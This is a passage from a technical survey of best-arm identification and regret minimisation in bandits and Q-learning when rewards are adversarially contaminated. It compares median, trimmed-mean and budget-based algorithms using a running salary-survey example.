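The proof starts from an uncorrupted problem known to be hard and shows that corrupted samples could look exactly like samples from it. The usual hard problems use arms whose rewards are only 0 or 1, but such rewards violate the assumption that F rises steadily around its median. Bell-shaped reward distributions satisfy this assumption, but it is unclear how to shift their medians by exactly U.

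Altschuler and colleagues therefore use "smoothed Bernoulli" arms. With probability one half, the reward from such an arm is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The median reward is p, and distinguishing an arm with parameter p from one with parameter q takes on the order of 1/(p − q)² samples.

Suppose two such arms have medians 0.6 and 0.5, and ε = 0.05. The same samples could come from arms with true medians of 0.65 and 0.45 if an oblivious adversary plants zeros in the better arm and ones in the other. The true gap is then 0.2, the bias of each arm is 0.05, and the effective gap is 0.1. A learner that solves this corrupted problem also solves the uncorrupted one, so it needs at least as many samples as an uncorrupted problem with a gap of 0.1. A malicious adversary can produce the same samples from arms with true medians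 of 0.7 and 0.4.

### The logarithm that remains

The upper bound for successive elimination contains log(k/(δΔ)), while the lower bound contains only log(1/δ). Altschuler and colleagues left open whether the factor involving the number of arms, k, can be removed. They suggested adapting lil'UCB, an algorithm by Kevin Jamieson and colleagues. This would require a bound on the median that holds after every number of pulls r, with a margin that shrinks like √(log log r/r).

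Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, prove such a bound for independent, uncorrupted samples. After 11,500 samples, their margin is about 2.0 percentiles at a failure probability of 2.5 percent, while the margin α_r in Pat's problem corresponds to 6.5 percentiles. In Howard and Ramdas's simulations, a bandit algorithm based on the new bound needed between a fiftieth and a fifth as many samples as earlier methods.

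No later paper appears to have closed the gap for corrupted samples, but the flags from the proof of Lemma 6 allow a partial extension beyond both papers. Let q be the (½ + s)-quantile of an arm's true rewards, which is the highest a prescient adversary can push the median. Each sample has probability exactly one half of being false or having a true reward of at least q. If rewards are indexed by pull count, these events are like independent tosses of a fair coin, so Howard and Ramdas's bound applies to them.

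Let u be their margin. With high probability, the (½ − u)-quantile of the observed rewards never exceeds q. By the same argument, the (½ + u)-quantile never falls below the lowest point the adversary can reach. A learner can therefore drop an arm once its (½ + u)-quantile is below another arm's (½ − u)-quantile. If the effective gaps are positive, this rule is very unlikely to drop the best arm, and it doesn't use ε, B or m₂. But it still requires a union bound over the arms, so the logarithm of k remains.

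### What the malicious adversary costs Pat

Altschuler and colleagues remark that the rate for malicious adversaries is worse by at most a "factor of 2". This applies to the bias, which grows by a factor of 2(1 − ε). The number of samples can grow by more than a factor of 2, because it depends on the inverse square of what remains of the true gap after subtracting the biases.

| Contamination rate ε | Effective gap, oblivious or prescient (thousands) | Effective gap, malicious (thousands) | Ratio of required samples |
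|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.0 | 22 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 18.7 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 8% | 15.3 | 8 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 12.9 | 4 | 10.4 |
| 11% | 11.6 | 2 | 34 |
| 12% | 10.4 | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column ignores small differences in the logarithms. Including them, the formulas for uniform exploration give a ratio of 11.3 at ε = 0.1. The tighter versions of the two median bounds lower the requirements to about 650 and 5,500 replies per department, a ratio of 8.4. For Pat's departments, the malicious adversary more than doubles the number of samples once ε reaches about 5.6 percent. A better algorithm could not avoid this increase in general, because the lower bound also grows with the inverse square of the effective gap.

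### Ranking arms by a trimmed mean

In *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, Arpan Mukherjee and colleagues object that the arm with the highest median need not be the best arm as usually defined, the one with the highest mean. They look for the arm with the highest mean against an oblivious adversary. They assume that the true rewards are sub-Gaussian with a known scale σ, that ε has a known upper bound below one half, and that the gap between the means exceeds the biases in their estimates. Each bias is of order σε√log(1/ε), and no estimator can improve on this order for sub-Gaussian rewards in general.

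Their estimator is a trimmed mean. It discards a fraction ε/2 of the observations at each end and averages the rest. They use it in two algorithms:

- The first is successive elimination with the trimmed mean in place of the median.

- The second is gap-based. It compares the leading arm with the rival whose confidence interval overlaps most with the leader's, and pulls whichever of the two has the wider interval. It stops when the intervals no longer overlap. It also pulls every arm at least √t times in t rounds, which gets round the failure of effective gaps to add up.

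Mukherjee and colleagues show that, as δ approaches 0, the gap-based algorithm's expected number of pulls is at most log(1/δ) times the larger of two terms. One term matches their lower bound up to a constant. The other is 8k/ε², because both algorithms pull each arm at least (8/ε²)·log(1/δ) times. The algorithms therefore get slower as ε, the bound on the corruption, gets smaller. At δ = 5 percent, the minimum is about 2,400 pulls per arm for ε = 0.1 and 240,000 for ε = 0.01.

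The trimming is also too light for the stated guarantee. If a tenth of department B's replies are false and all give a salary of ten million, cutting 5 percent from each end leaves half of the false replies in the data. The trimmed mean is then about 634 thousand instead of 80 thousand, and larger false values raise it without limit. The proof assumes that trimming removes all such values, but this would require cutting slightly more than ε from each end.

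Their experiments do not reveal this problem, because the adversary draws its false rewards from uniform distributions chosen so that the best arm stays the same. The tests at ε = 0.1 were as follows:

- **Synthetic rewards.** Four arms had bell-shaped rewards with means of 2.5, 2.3, 2 and 0.6. Median-based elimination needed slightly fewer samples than elimination with the trimmed mean.

- **Content recommendation.** The task was to find the funniest of four captions from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest, which readers had rated from 1 to 3.

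- **Drug testing.** The task was to find the most effective of four compounds against a protein called ACVRL1. The source data set covers 641 compounds, of which 189 had been tested on this protein.

The gap-based algorithm needed the fewest samples in all three tests, but only with confidence intervals narrower than the theory supports. With the intervals from the proof, the elimination algorithm with the trimmed mean did better than the gap-based one. The caption and drug tests used real data only for the means and drew simulated rewards from bell curves. The mean and median of a bell curve are equal, so these tests cannot show an advantage of ranking arms by mean rather than median.

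Mukherjee and colleagues also compared the two estimators on a pair of log-normal arms, which have a long upper tail. The means are 4.5 and 5.9 and the medians 2.72 and 2.86, so the second arm is better by either measure. Finding it by median takes more samples because the medians are closer together. If the arms exchanged their medians but kept their spreads, the two measures would disagree, because the first arm would have the higher median and the second would still have the higher mean, 5.6 against 4.7.

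The right criterion depends on the purpose. Pat will receive one salary, so the median describes a typical outcome. For a website that earns money from every click, the total matters, so the mean is the right criterion.

### When the number of pulls is fixed

Sometimes the learner has a fixed number of pulls T and wants the smallest possible chance of error. *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2020) studies this problem for rewards between 0 and 1. The adversary's corruption budget C limits the total change to the rewards over the run. Each round, the adversary sees every arm's true reward before changing any, but it does not know which arm the learner will pull.

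Their algorithm divides the pulls into phases. In each phase, it repeatedly pulls a random remaining arm, then keeps the arms with the highest averages. The standard successive halving algorithm works the same way but pulls arms on a fixed schedule, so an adversary that knows the schedule can use its whole budget on the arm that is about to be pulled. With k arms, random pulls let the learner tolerate a budget about k times as large. The algorithms of Altschuler and colleagues do not need random pulls because chance, not the adversary's budget, limits how often each arm's samples are false.

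Zhong and colleagues consider a company that has 1,000 tests to choose among ten vaccine designs. If the best design leads by 0.2, the version that halves the number of remaining designs in each phase has a guarantee for corruption budgets below about 6, and the single-phase version has one for budgets below 25. No algorithm can reliably find the best design once the budget exceeds about 400. It is not known whether any algorithm can do so for budgets between 25 and 400.

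In *Best of both worlds*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) do not distinguish between true and false rewards. An adversary may fix all rewards in advance, and the best arm is the one with the highest total, so a false salary of 900 thousand would count in full. In this setting, pulling arms uniformly at random is close to optimal. They prove that no learner can be as robust as uniform pulling and also achieve the best possible error rate on every problem with random rewards. Their algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of the best achievable compromise. The work dates from 2018, and the 2026 version adds computer-checked proofs in Lean.

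## A limit on the corrupted fraction of each arm's rewards

In the three models of Altschuler and colleagues, each sample is corrupted with probability ε. Niss and Tewari instead require that, at every point in the run, at most a fraction ε of the rewards seen so far from each arm be corrupted. They had education in mind, where a bandit algorithm might show students several explanations of a maths problem and learn from their ratings which one helps most. Because every student who gets a poor explanation is worse off, they measure success by regret rather than by the final choice.

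### A cap compared with a coin

The adversary sees the true rewards of all arms in all rounds before the run begins. In each round, it sees which arm the learner picks and then chooses the reward the learner observes, which can be any value. The only limit is that after any number n of pulls of an arm, at most εn of that arm's observed rewards can be corrupted.

Because this adversary can choose its targets, it can move a median as far as the malicious adversary can when there are many replies. In Pat's departments, that is 10 thousand at ε = 0.1. It can also choose when to corrupt replies. If it leaves the first 100 replies from a department alone, it can falsify the next 11 in a row, since 11 of 111 is below a tenth. After 900 true replies, it can falsify 100 in a row. If independent coin flips with probability 0.1 decided which replies were falsified, a given run of 11 would be entirely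 false once in 100 billion cases.

Early in the run, corrupting each reward independently with probability one tenth is more dangerous than corruption capped throughout the run at one tenth of each arm's rewards. The cap rules out any corruption among an arm's first nine rewards, while independent corruption has a 61 percent chance of affecting at least one of them.

Niss and Tewari write that they generalise the coin model, but a coin with probability ε does not obey a cap of ε. Its share of false replies repeatedly exceeds ε, however long the survey lasts. *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the length of the warm-up period after which a somewhat higher cap holds. For two departments and a coin with probability 0.1, the share of false replies stays below 15 percent from about the 1,800th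 reply onwards, with 95 percent confidence.

### Regret that leaves out the planted values

*Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) defines two kinds of regret for corrupted rewards. Both start from the total true reward of the best arm. The first, which Niss and Tewari call uncontaminated regret, subtracts the true rewards of the arms the learner pulled. The second subtracts the rewards the learner observed, including the corrupted ones.

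Niss and Tewari argue that the second measure is a poor indicator of how well an algorithm performs. Suppose the best explanation has an average rating of 9 and another has an average of 8. A learner that shows the worse one to 1,000 students has an uncontaminated regret of 1,000 points. If an adversary changes 50 of the ratings to 1,000, the observed total is about 57,600 and the second measure is about −48,600. For a learner that always shows the best explanation but has 50 ratings changed to −1,000, the second measure is about +50,450. Lower regret is better, so the second measure ranks this learner far below the one that always showed the worse explanation.

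Uncontaminated regret suits cases in which only the recorded reward is wrong. For example, a student who ticks a box at random has still learned as much from the explanation.

### Two ways to trim an average

Niss and Tewari rank arms by their means, using either of two estimators. Both need a number α that is at least ε.

- The trimmed mean, familiar from the previous section, here drops a fraction α of the observations at each end.
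- The shorth mean finds the shortest interval that contains a fraction 1 − α of the observations and averages those.

Lighter trimming can leave arbitrarily large false values in place. Removing a full ε fraction of an arm's rewards from both the highest and the lowest values prevents this, because any remaining false value lies between two genuine ones.

Which estimator works better depends on the false values. Suppose a tenth of department B's replies are false and α = 0.1. If the false replies are all 900 thousand, the shorth mean discards only those and returns the true mean of 80 thousand. The trimmed mean discards them and the lowest tenth of the replies, and returns 85.6 thousand. If the false replies are all 130 thousand, the top of the genuine range, the trimmed mean is still 85.6 thousand, but the shorth mean rises to 90.5 thousand because the shortest interval now includes the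 false replies. For uniformly distributed salaries, the shorth mean therefore does badly against moderate, one-sided false values, although Niss and Tewari expected it to do well against them.

Their error bounds assume that the true rewards are sub-Gaussian with scale σ. With probability at least 1 − 4/t², for any t ≥ n, the error of the trimmed mean of n rewards is at most

(σ/(1 − 2α))·[√(4·log t/n) + 4α√(6·log t)],

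and the error of the shorth mean, for α below one third, is at most

(σ/(1 − 2α))·[√(4·log t/n) + ((6α − 8α²)/(1 − α))·√(6·log t)].

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the effect of corruption. It grows slowly with t because the proof assumes that every surviving false value is as extreme as the most extreme genuine one. This assumption makes the bounds very loose. At α = 0.1 and t = 1,000, the second terms are 3.2σ and 4.6σ, or 93,000 and 134,000 for Pat's departments.

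### The crUCB algorithm

An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each arm's estimated reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus is large for arms the learner has rarely pulled, so the algorithm keeps returning to them until it has enough evidence to rule them out. Niss and Tewari's version, crUCB, pulls every arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest value of

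estimate + (σ₀/(1 − 2α))·√(4·log t/N),

where the estimate is a trimmed or shorth mean, N is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm and σ₀ is an upper bound on σ. The learner has to know α and σ₀ in advance.

With K arms and T rounds, the uncontaminated regret is at most 8σ₀√(KT·log T), plus 15 times the sum of the gaps between the best arm and the others. Apart from constants, this is the usual bound for a UCB algorithm without corruption. For the trimmed mean it requires

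ε ≤ α ≤ Δ/(4(Δ + 4σ₀√(6·log T))),

where Δ is the smallest gap. For the shorth mean, a 9 replaces the second 4. (Since crUCB picks an arm afresh before every pull, the guarantee also needs rewards indexed by pull count, for the reasons given in the section on correlation.)

Niss and Tewari call this condition "quite strong". For Pat's departments and 1,000 questionnaires, ε must be below 0.8 percent, which allows at most seven false replies in the whole survey. The malicious adversary needs a corruption rate of 12 percent to hide the difference between the departments, so most of the restriction comes from the loose error bound, not the problem itself. If ε is larger but below one quarter, a weaker bound holds with an extra term of order σ₀αT/(1 − 4α), up to logarithms. That term grows linearly with the number of rounds. No algorithm can avoid linear growth once ε is large enough for the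 adversary to make two arms look the same.

### Simulations with and without the cap

The simulations used the set-up described earlier, with five arms and 1,000 rounds. The average rating was 9 for the best arm and 8 for the other four. Results were averaged over ten runs. Niss and Tewari tested contamination rates of 5 and 10 percent, although their theorem would have required a rate below 0.75 percent.

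The main adversary tossed a coin in every round, so it broke the cap in almost every run. It drew its false ratings at random from ranges that lowered the best arm's average and raised the others'. The rivals were:

- UCB1, a standard algorithm for genuine random rewards
- EXP3, which assumes that an adversary sets all the rewards
- EXP3++ and Tsallis-Inf, designed to work in both of those settings
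- RUCB-MAB, the median-based algorithm of Kapoor and colleagues

Without corruption, EXP3, EXP3++ and Tsallis-Inf had much higher regret than the UCB algorithms. As the corruption rate rose, Tsallis-Inf, the best of those three, got worse, while both versions of crUCB changed only slightly. RUCB-MAB performed about as well as crUCB. Overestimating α raised the regret only slightly, even without corruption. The regret was more sensitive to σ₀, rising when σ₀ was set too high and often falling when it was set too low.

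So breaking the cap did little harm when the false ratings were spread over the run, but a lot in the attack described earlier, where they all came at the start. A 5 percent cap would have ruled out that attack, since the first 19 ratings of each arm would have had to be genuine. Niss and Tewari also concede that their simulated adversaries were simple and made little use of the knowledge the model gives them.

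### Medians and a single early attack

Kapoor and colleagues also use a coin flip to decide whether the adversary can corrupt each reward. Their adversary can adapt to what has happened so far, but its changes to the rewards must be bounded. Their algorithm, RUCB-MAB, is UCB with the median in place of the mean. Niss and Tewari note that its regret guarantee covers only normally distributed rewards.

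Guan and colleagues allowed the corrupted rewards to be unbounded and showed that RUCB-MAB then fails. In each round, their adversary gets a chance to attack with probability ρ, which corresponds to ε. It knows the reward history, the reward distributions and which arm the learner has just pulled, but it cannot choose the rounds in which it gets that chance.

Suppose the adversary corrupts the first pull of the best arm. That arm's median is then the single false reward, a large negative number. The arm's bonus grows until it is pulled again, but only like the square root of log t. If the false reward is 20 below the rival's median and the bonus is √(4·log t), the learner does not return to the best arm for about 10⁴³ rounds. This happens with probability ρ, so the expected regret grows in proportion to T. crUCB also starts with one pull per arm, so it is open to the same attack when a coin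 flip decides whether each reward can be corrupted, but the cap on the corrupted fraction of each arm's rewards protects it.

The remedy is to force some exploration. Guan and colleagues' med-E-UCB divides the run into blocks and begins each block with a few extra pulls of every arm, so that no arm has fewer than about b·log t pulls. With the settings in their simulations (b = 4), each arm gets 28 pulls at the start and only 19 more forced pulls over 100,000 rounds. At ρ = 0.125, the chance that half or more of an arm's first 28 rewards are false is below two in a million. A second algorithm, med-ε-greedy, pulls the arm with the highest median except in occasional rounds when it picks an arm at random, and these rounds provide enough exploration by themselves.

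Both algorithms have regret of order log T, on average and with high probability. The main condition is that, for some s above ρ, the (½ − s)-quantile of the best arm is higher than the (½ + s)-quantile of every other arm. For Pat's departments, this requires ρ to be below 12 percent. That is the limit for the malicious adversary, although an adversary that cannot choose its targets would have to corrupt 19.4 percent of each department's rewards to make the departments indistinguishable. The proof counts false samples without using the fact that they occur at random.

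Guan and colleagues simulated ten arms with normal rewards, means of 2, 4, …, 20 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversary shifted rewards by up to 1,800, downwards for the best arm and upwards for the rest. At attack rates of 12.5 and 30 percent, only the two new algorithms had logarithmic regret. RUCB-MAB, EXP3, the ordinary UCB algorithm and a UCB algorithm for heavy-tailed rewards all had regret that grew linearly, and UCB with a trimmed mean also did much worse than the new algorithms. For these arms the theorems cover attack rates up to 34 percent, but they require much more forced exploration than the simulations used. At a rate of 30 percent, b would have to be above 1,000 instead of 4.

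Both algorithms were also tested on real radios. A receiver chose among five channels every two seconds, and a jammer cut the signal quality from 28–41 decibels to 5–10 decibels. In a run of 2,000 rounds, both algorithms settled on the best channel.

### CRIMED and the smallest possible regret

Sharper results are possible when the adversary is oblivious, meaning that it sees nothing during the run. For heavy-tailed rewards, Basu proposed HuberUCB, which uses Huber's robust estimator of the mean and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible regret. Agrawal and colleagues removed that factor for normal rewards with known variance.

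The lower bound of Agrawal and colleagues depends on how quickly data can distinguish two arms. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is the average evidence that one sample from the first gives against the second. Agrawal and colleagues take an inferior arm and an alternative arm that would be at least as good as the best one, corrupt both at rate ε so that they look as similar as possible, and compute the divergence between the results. If kl is the smallest value of this divergence, an algorithm that performs well on every problem must pull the inferior arm at least about log(T)/kl times under the worst corruption.

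For normal rewards with standard deviation σ, kl is zero unless the gap exceeds

2σ·Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. This is twice the unavoidable bias of the median under oblivious corruption, and at ε = 0.1 it is 0.28σ. Below it, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret.

Above that threshold, corruption still slows learning. For a gap of one standard deviation and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 7.1·log T pulls of the inferior arm, compared with 2·log T without corruption. Because any single observation may be false, the number of pulls at ε = 0.1 cannot fall below about 0.57·log T, however large the gap.

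CRIMED first pulls every arm a minimum number of times, then pulls the arm with the lowest index. An arm that has been pulled N times has index N × d + log N, where d is the corrupted divergence between that arm and the leader. CRIMED estimates each arm's mean by the median of its rewards. Because the worst corruption shrinks the observed gap by twice the unavoidable bias, CRIMED adds that amount back before computing the divergence.

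For any ε below one half, the number of inferior pulls matches the lower bound exactly as T tends to infinity, provided every gap exceeds the minimum. The guarantee for a finite number of rounds is much weaker because it contains a correction that shrinks like one over the square root of log log log T. For a gap of one standard deviation at ε = 0.1, this correction makes the guarantee uninformative for any run of realistic length.

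The experiments are more encouraging, though they cover only ε = 0.01. The three arms had means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds. When the planted values were around 10 for the two weaker arms and −20 for the best one, the same type of algorithm without protection against corruption had linear regret. CRIMED's regret was logarithmic and lower than Basu's method's, even with heavy-tailed planted values.

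The table compares the highest contamination rates that the theorems allow for normal rewards, by gap size. The crUCB figures are for the trimmed mean and 1,000 rounds.

| Algorithm | What limits the false rewards | What the adversary sees | Gap 0.5σ | Gap σ | Gap 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crUCB | Cap for each arm | All true rewards, and the arm just pulled | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| med-E-UCB, med-ε-greedy | Coin | Past rewards, and the arm just pulled | 9.9% | 19.1% | 34.1% |
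| CRIMED | Coin | Nothing during the run | 16.5% | 27.7% | 40.6% |

No algorithm could tolerate more corruption than CRIMED does in its setting. crUCB's figures are low only partly because its adversary is stronger. Even an adversary that chooses which rewards to corrupt needs a rate of 19.1 percent to make two normal arms identical when their means differ by σ.

### Contaminated rewards in Q-learning

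In reinforcement learning, an action also affects the situation, or state, in which the learner makes its next choice. A bandit problem is the special case with only one state. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the total future reward, discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) extended the coin model to this setting. At each step, the observed reward is corrupted with probability ε, and the corrupted value may depend on everything that has happened so far. The true rewards need only have variance at most σ².

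The algorithm stores all observed rewards for each state-action pair and estimates their mean with a trimmed mean. A trimmed mean can still occasionally fail, and one extreme estimate could distort other entries in the table, because Q-learning computes each entry from others. The algorithm therefore replaces any estimate outside a plausible range with zero, and it narrows the range as data accumulate.

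After T steps, the error in the table has one part that shrinks like 1/√T, as in ordinary Q-learning, and another of order σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)) that remains, where λ is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair. Maity and Mitra proved that an error of order σ√ε/(1 − γ) is unavoidable, even for a learner that observes a reward for every pair in every step.

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose ε = 0.1 and σ = 1. In the first case, an action always gives a reward of 0, and the adversary replaces it with 3.18 whenever it can. In the second, the action gives 3.18 with probability 1/9 and 0 otherwise, and the adversary replaces the reward with 0 whenever it can. The learner sees 3.18 in a tenth of the steps in both cases, but the true means are 0 and 0.35, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.18 in one of them. If the learner can repeat the action forever and γ is 0.9, the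 error in the discounted total is ten times as large.

Reducing ε a hundredfold reduces this error only about tenfold, because a rarer reward can be larger without exceeding the permitted variance. Stronger assumptions about the rewards give smaller errors. The error is of order ε√log(1/ε) for the mean of sub-Gaussian rewards, and of order ε for the median of rewards whose distribution function rises steadily around the median. If the learner knows that a pair always gives the same reward, the error disappears, because more than half of the observations eventually equal that reward, and so does their median.

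The lower bound of Maity and Mitra does not contain the factor 1/λ, and their later paper, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, removed it from the upper bound as well. The new algorithm estimates all the rewards from a long batch of data before it updates the table, so a rarely visited pair no longer magnifies the corruption. In the paper's test environment, with 100 states and 40 actions, λ is at most 1/4,000, so the earlier bound on the corruption error was at least 4,000 times larger. The improvement relies on the coin, which prevents the adversary from concentrating its false rewards on the rare pairs.

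The batched algorithm also tolerates false reports of the next state. These add an error proportional to their rate, not to its square root, because the table's entries have a known maximum size and the learner can clip anything larger. In simulations with planted rewards of minus one million, ordinary Q-learning had very large errors even at a contamination rate of 0.1 percent, while the batched version stayed close to the correct values.

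## A total corruption budget, spent before or after the learner chooses

A corruption budget C limits the total amount by which an adversary can change rewards over the whole run. The adversary chooses which rounds to corrupt and may use the entire budget in the first few. By contrast, a contamination rate limits how often rewards are false, and the cap of Niss and Tewari limits the false share of each arm's rewards. How much harm an adversary with budget C can do depends on whether it must act before or after the learner picks an arm.

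### The budget, round by round

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the budget model. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, both before and after corruption. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner assigns a probability to each of the K arms.
2. Every arm generates a true reward from its own distribution.
3. The adversary sees these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds. It may then change the reward of any arm.
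4. The learner draws an arm and sees that arm's reward, which may be false.

The corruption in a round is the largest change to any single arm's reward, and the total over all rounds may be at most C. Suppose a visitor to a news site would click the first of two headlines but not the second, and the adversary reverses both results. Each reward changes by 1, but the round adds only 1 to the total, not 2. It would also add 1 if the adversary reversed only one result, even if the learner then showed the other headline.

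Early corruption is again the main danger, because false rewards in roughly the first log T rounds can make an elimination algorithm permanently drop the best arm.

No algorithm can avoid all loss. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, an adversary can make them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average.

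### How random draws dilute corruption

Choosing arms randomly protects a learner against this adversary, as in the algorithm of Zhong and colleagues. Suppose the learner pulls an arm with probability 1 percent in each of 10,000 rounds, or about 100 times. If the adversary adds a total of 50 to this arm's rewards, spread over the rounds, only about 1 percent of that total, or 0.5, enters the learner's data. The arm's observed average rises by 0.005. If the adversary had known which rounds to change, it could have added all 50 to those 100 rewards and raised the average by 0.5.

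Lykouris and colleagues built an algorithm on this effect. The simplest version assumes a known budget C and runs two copies of an elimination algorithm. Each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. At C = 50, the slow copy receives about one unit of corruption on average, and no more than six with 95 percent probability. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

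If the learner does not know C, it runs about log₂ T copies, each half as likely to run as the one before. For a million rounds that makes 20 copies. Whatever the true budget is, one of the copies is slow enough to withstand it, and its decisions override those of all the faster ones. The price is that the faster copies may go on pulling a bad arm until the slower one has enough evidence against it. Up to logarithms, the regret is at most of order

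KC · Σ 1/Δ,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms, Δ is an arm's gap in mean reward, and C is at least 1.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the multiplication by an addition. Their algorithm, BARBAR, has regret of order

KC + Σ (1/Δ) · log T · log((K/δ)·log T)

with probability at least 1 − δ, and it does not need to know C either. With ten arms, nine gaps of 0.1 and a budget of 100, the two bounds are about 90,000 and 1,090 before constants and logarithms.

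BARBAR works in epochs of growing length. Within an epoch, it draws each arm with probability proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the arm's gap as estimated in the previous epoch. It ignores all older data, so early corruption loses its influence. It also never drops an arm for good, so an arm that looked poor because of false rewards gets another chance. But the constants are large. With ten arms, a million rounds and δ = 5 percent, the first epoch takes about 106,000 rounds, during which BARBAR pulls all arms equally often.

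### An attacker that acts after the pull

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker that sees which arm the learner has pulled and what reward the arm gave before deciding what reward the learner will observe. They had in mind large industrial systems where separate modules select the arm, collect the reward and update the algorithm. Someone with access to the data passing between these modules would know both the arm and the reward.

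The attacker pays only for changes to rewards that the learner would have seen. If X is the true reward of the pulled arm and X̃ is what the learner observes, the budget requires

Σ |X − X̃| ≤ C,

with the sum taken over all rounds.

Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker whose budget grows like log T can make two standard algorithms pull an inferior arm in almost every round. These algorithms pull arms that look inferior only about log T times, so once the best arm looks inferior, the attacker rarely needs to corrupt another reward. The learner can't protect itself by randomizing its choices, because the attacker sees which arm was drawn before corrupting the reward.

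### Ten arms and a budget of 50

An example separates the effect of randomisation from the effect of the order of moves. One of ten arms always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other nine always give 0. The learner tries arms until it sees a reward of 0.5, then stays with that arm. The adversary has a budget of 50 and uses it only to change the good arm's observed reward from 0.5 to 0. Each change uses 0.5 of the budget, so the adversary can do this 100 times. The table shows the learner's approximate expected regret, measured in true rewards.

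| | Learner rotates through the arms | Learner draws arms at random |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary acts before the draw | 450 | 50 |
| Attacker acts after the pull | 450 | 450 |

An adversary that acts after seeing the learner's choice uses its budget only when the learner pulls the good arm. It can make that arm look bad for 100 pulls, and by then the learner has pulled the other arms about 900 times. An adversary that must act before the learner chooses can do the same if the learner rotates through the arms in a fixed order, because it knows which arm comes next.

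If the learner draws arms at random, an adversary that moves first can't know when the good arm will be drawn, so it has to hide that arm in every round. Its budget runs out after 100 rounds, in which the learner loses about 45. The learner then needs ten more rounds on average to find the good arm, and loses another 4.5 in that time.

No other order of pulls would avoid the larger loss. In the first 500 rounds, a learner can pull at most four arms more than 100 times, so at least six arms could still be the hidden good one. If the good arm is among them, the learner has pulled other arms at least 400 times and lost at least 200.

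*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to prove that an attacker with budget C can always cause regret of order KC. It contrasts this with added regret of order C when the adversary must act before the learner chooses, and cites two papers for the smaller bound. But the theorem in one of them, by Gupta and colleagues, contains KC, and that paper leaves open whether the factor K can be removed in general. The separation by a factor of K therefore depends on the other paper, by Junyan Liu and colleagues (2021).

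### Widening the confidence intervals

A learner that knows C can defend itself against the attacker with a small change to successive elimination. After N pulls of an arm, a total change of C can move the arm's average by at most C/N. The learner adds this amount to the usual margin for chance and uses

√(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N

as the radius of each confidence interval. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best arm then survives, whatever the attacker does within its budget.

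Pat now ranks the same two departments by their means, which are also 104 and 80 thousand. Every reply must lie between 30 and 154 thousand, and Pat sends out at most 10,000 questionnaires. The reply counts that follow assume δ = 5 percent and ignore chance variation in the observed averages. If C = 0, Pat can drop department B after about 1,450 replies from each department. If Pat instead allows for a total change of 10 million, enough to move 80 replies across the whole permitted range, the margin becomes small enough to drop B after about 2,880 replies per department, or about 3,500 if an attacker actually uses the whole budget to narrow the difference.

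The regret follows from the number of pulls an inferior arm survives. The margin for chance falls below the gap Δ after about log(KT/δ)/Δ² pulls, and the margin for corruption does so after about C/Δ pulls. Each of these pulls loses Δ. Adding up the arms gives

Σ log(KT/δ)/Δ + KC,

up to constants, which matches the lower bound. Lykouris and colleagues had used the same intervals, but their theorem contains C/Δ for each arm. They remarked that C alone would do, and Wang and colleagues supplied the proof.

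The term C/N shrinks to zero as the learner collects more data. A fixed budget therefore delays the learner but causes no unavoidable bias, and with enough data the learner can detect any positive gap between the arms' mean rewards.

### When the learner does not know the budget

BARBAR doesn't need to know the corruption budget C when the adversary acts before the learner chooses, but not knowing C can greatly increase regret when the attacker acts afterwards. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proves that if an algorithm guarantees regret R without corruption, there is some problem in which an attacker with a budget of 2R causes regret proportional to T.

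Two possible worlds illustrate why. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5 in both. Arm B always gives 0.25 in the first world and 0.75 in the second. Suppose a learner guarantees a regret of at most 100 over a million rounds without corruption. In the first world, each pull of B adds 0.25 to the regret, so the learner can pull B at most 400 times.

In the second world B is the better arm, but an attacker can make its reward appear to be 0.25. The learner then observes exactly what it would in the first world, so it again pulls B at most 400 times. The attacker uses at most 200 units of corruption, and the learner loses about 250,000 in reward. The learner could have avoided this loss only by testing B more often, which would have broken its guarantee in the first world.

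Wang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can have a regret bound of the form polylog(T) + C^α when the budget C is unknown, where polylog(T) is any fixed power of log T. Such an algorithm would have polylog(T) regret without corruption, so an attacker with a budget of the same order could force linear regret. This contradicts the bound, which would still be a power of log T at that budget.

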